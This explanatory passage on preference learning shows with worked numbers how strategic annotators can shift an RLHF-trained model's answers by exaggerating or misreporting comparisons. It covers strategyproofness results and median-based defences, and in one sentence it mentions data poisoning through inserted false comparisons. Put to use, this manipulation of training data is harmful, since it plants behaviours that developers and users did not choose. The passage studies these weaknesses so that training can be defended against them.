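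Even with the weights, the result depends on arbitrary choices. A developer has to decide how to represent answers as points and which region counts as the space of possible answers. If the representation separates long answers from short ones more than it separates true answers from false ones, length will affect the weights more than truth does. The developer at least makes these choices openly, whereas duplicates can enter a dataset unnoticed.

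### Annotators who exaggerate

Annotators can also move the optimum by misreporting their preferences. Suppose two annotators compare A with B equally often. If both answer honestly, the first picks A 60% of the time and the second 40%. A policy fitted with the plain Luce rule then gives A a share of 0.5, the average of the two rates. If the first annotator always picks A instead, A's share rises to 0.7. If the second then always picks B, it returns to 0.5.

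Neither annotator needs extreme aims to end up there. Suppose each only wants the model to answer A as often as they would pick it. While the second is honest, the first can bring the model to their own rate of 60% by picking A 80% of the time. The second can then bring it down to their own rate of 40% by never picking A, and the first responds by always picking it. At that point neither can move the model closer to their own rate.

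The final share equals the share from honest answers only because the two annotators were symmetrical. If the first honestly picked A 90% of the time, honest answers would give A a share of 0.65, but if both annotators exaggerated, A would still get 0.5. When everyone exaggerates, the policy reflects how many people prefer A but not how strongly they prefer it.

Reward maximisation makes exaggeration more powerful. When the first annotator exaggerates alone, a policy trained with a uniform reference model and β = 0.1 gives A 99.98% of the time, compared with 70% under preference matching. Adding annotators protects a matching policy from exaggeration more than it protects a maximising one. Among a hundred equally active annotators, one who goes from choosing A 60% of the time to choosing it every time raises A's share by only 0.004. But if the honest votes were exactly tied, that increase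 would make a policy that maximises reward alone answer A every time.

With more than two answers, an annotator can gain by lying about answers other than their favourite. In the example from Procaccia and colleagues, Y wins after someone copies Z, but the first group prefers X and honestly picks Y over Z 91% of the time. If the group lowers this to 70%, the average win rates become 51% for X, 49% for Y and 50% for Z, so X wins. If the group always picks Z over Y, Z, its least favourite, wins with 57%. Successful manipulation can therefore require fairly precise knowledge of how everyone else will answer, which paid annotators rarely have.

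Many raters will never use the model, so they may have little reason to answer strategically. Users who rate the answers of a product they rely on have more to gain. Asking the same question twice wouldn't reveal strategic answers, because someone who always picks A for tactical reasons gives the same answers as someone who strongly prefers A. An attacker can also insert false comparisons to train a particular behaviour into the model, which is known as data poisoning.

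### The cost of removing the incentive

A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, and that a single strategic annotator among k can leave the policy substantially misaligned. It also shows that any strategyproof method must perform k times worse than the optimal policy. This is presumably a worst-case result, since annotators who agree with one another have no reason to misreport.

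Using the median instead of the average protects against exaggerated answers. Suppose a third annotator, who picks A 45% of the time, joins the original two. The median of 60%, 40% and 45% is 45%. If the first annotator always picks A, the median stays at 45%, while the average rises from 48% to 62%. The first annotator can change the median only by picking A less than 45% of the time, which would move it further from their own 60%. But the median would also stay at 45% if the first annotator honestly picked A 99% of the time, so a method that ignores exaggerated preferences also ignores strong ones.

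Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm based on a pessimistic median. Pessimism in learning from fixed data generally means using cautious estimates where the data are thin. The algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, and its guarantees require good coverage. With good coverage, it converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of annotators and samples grow.
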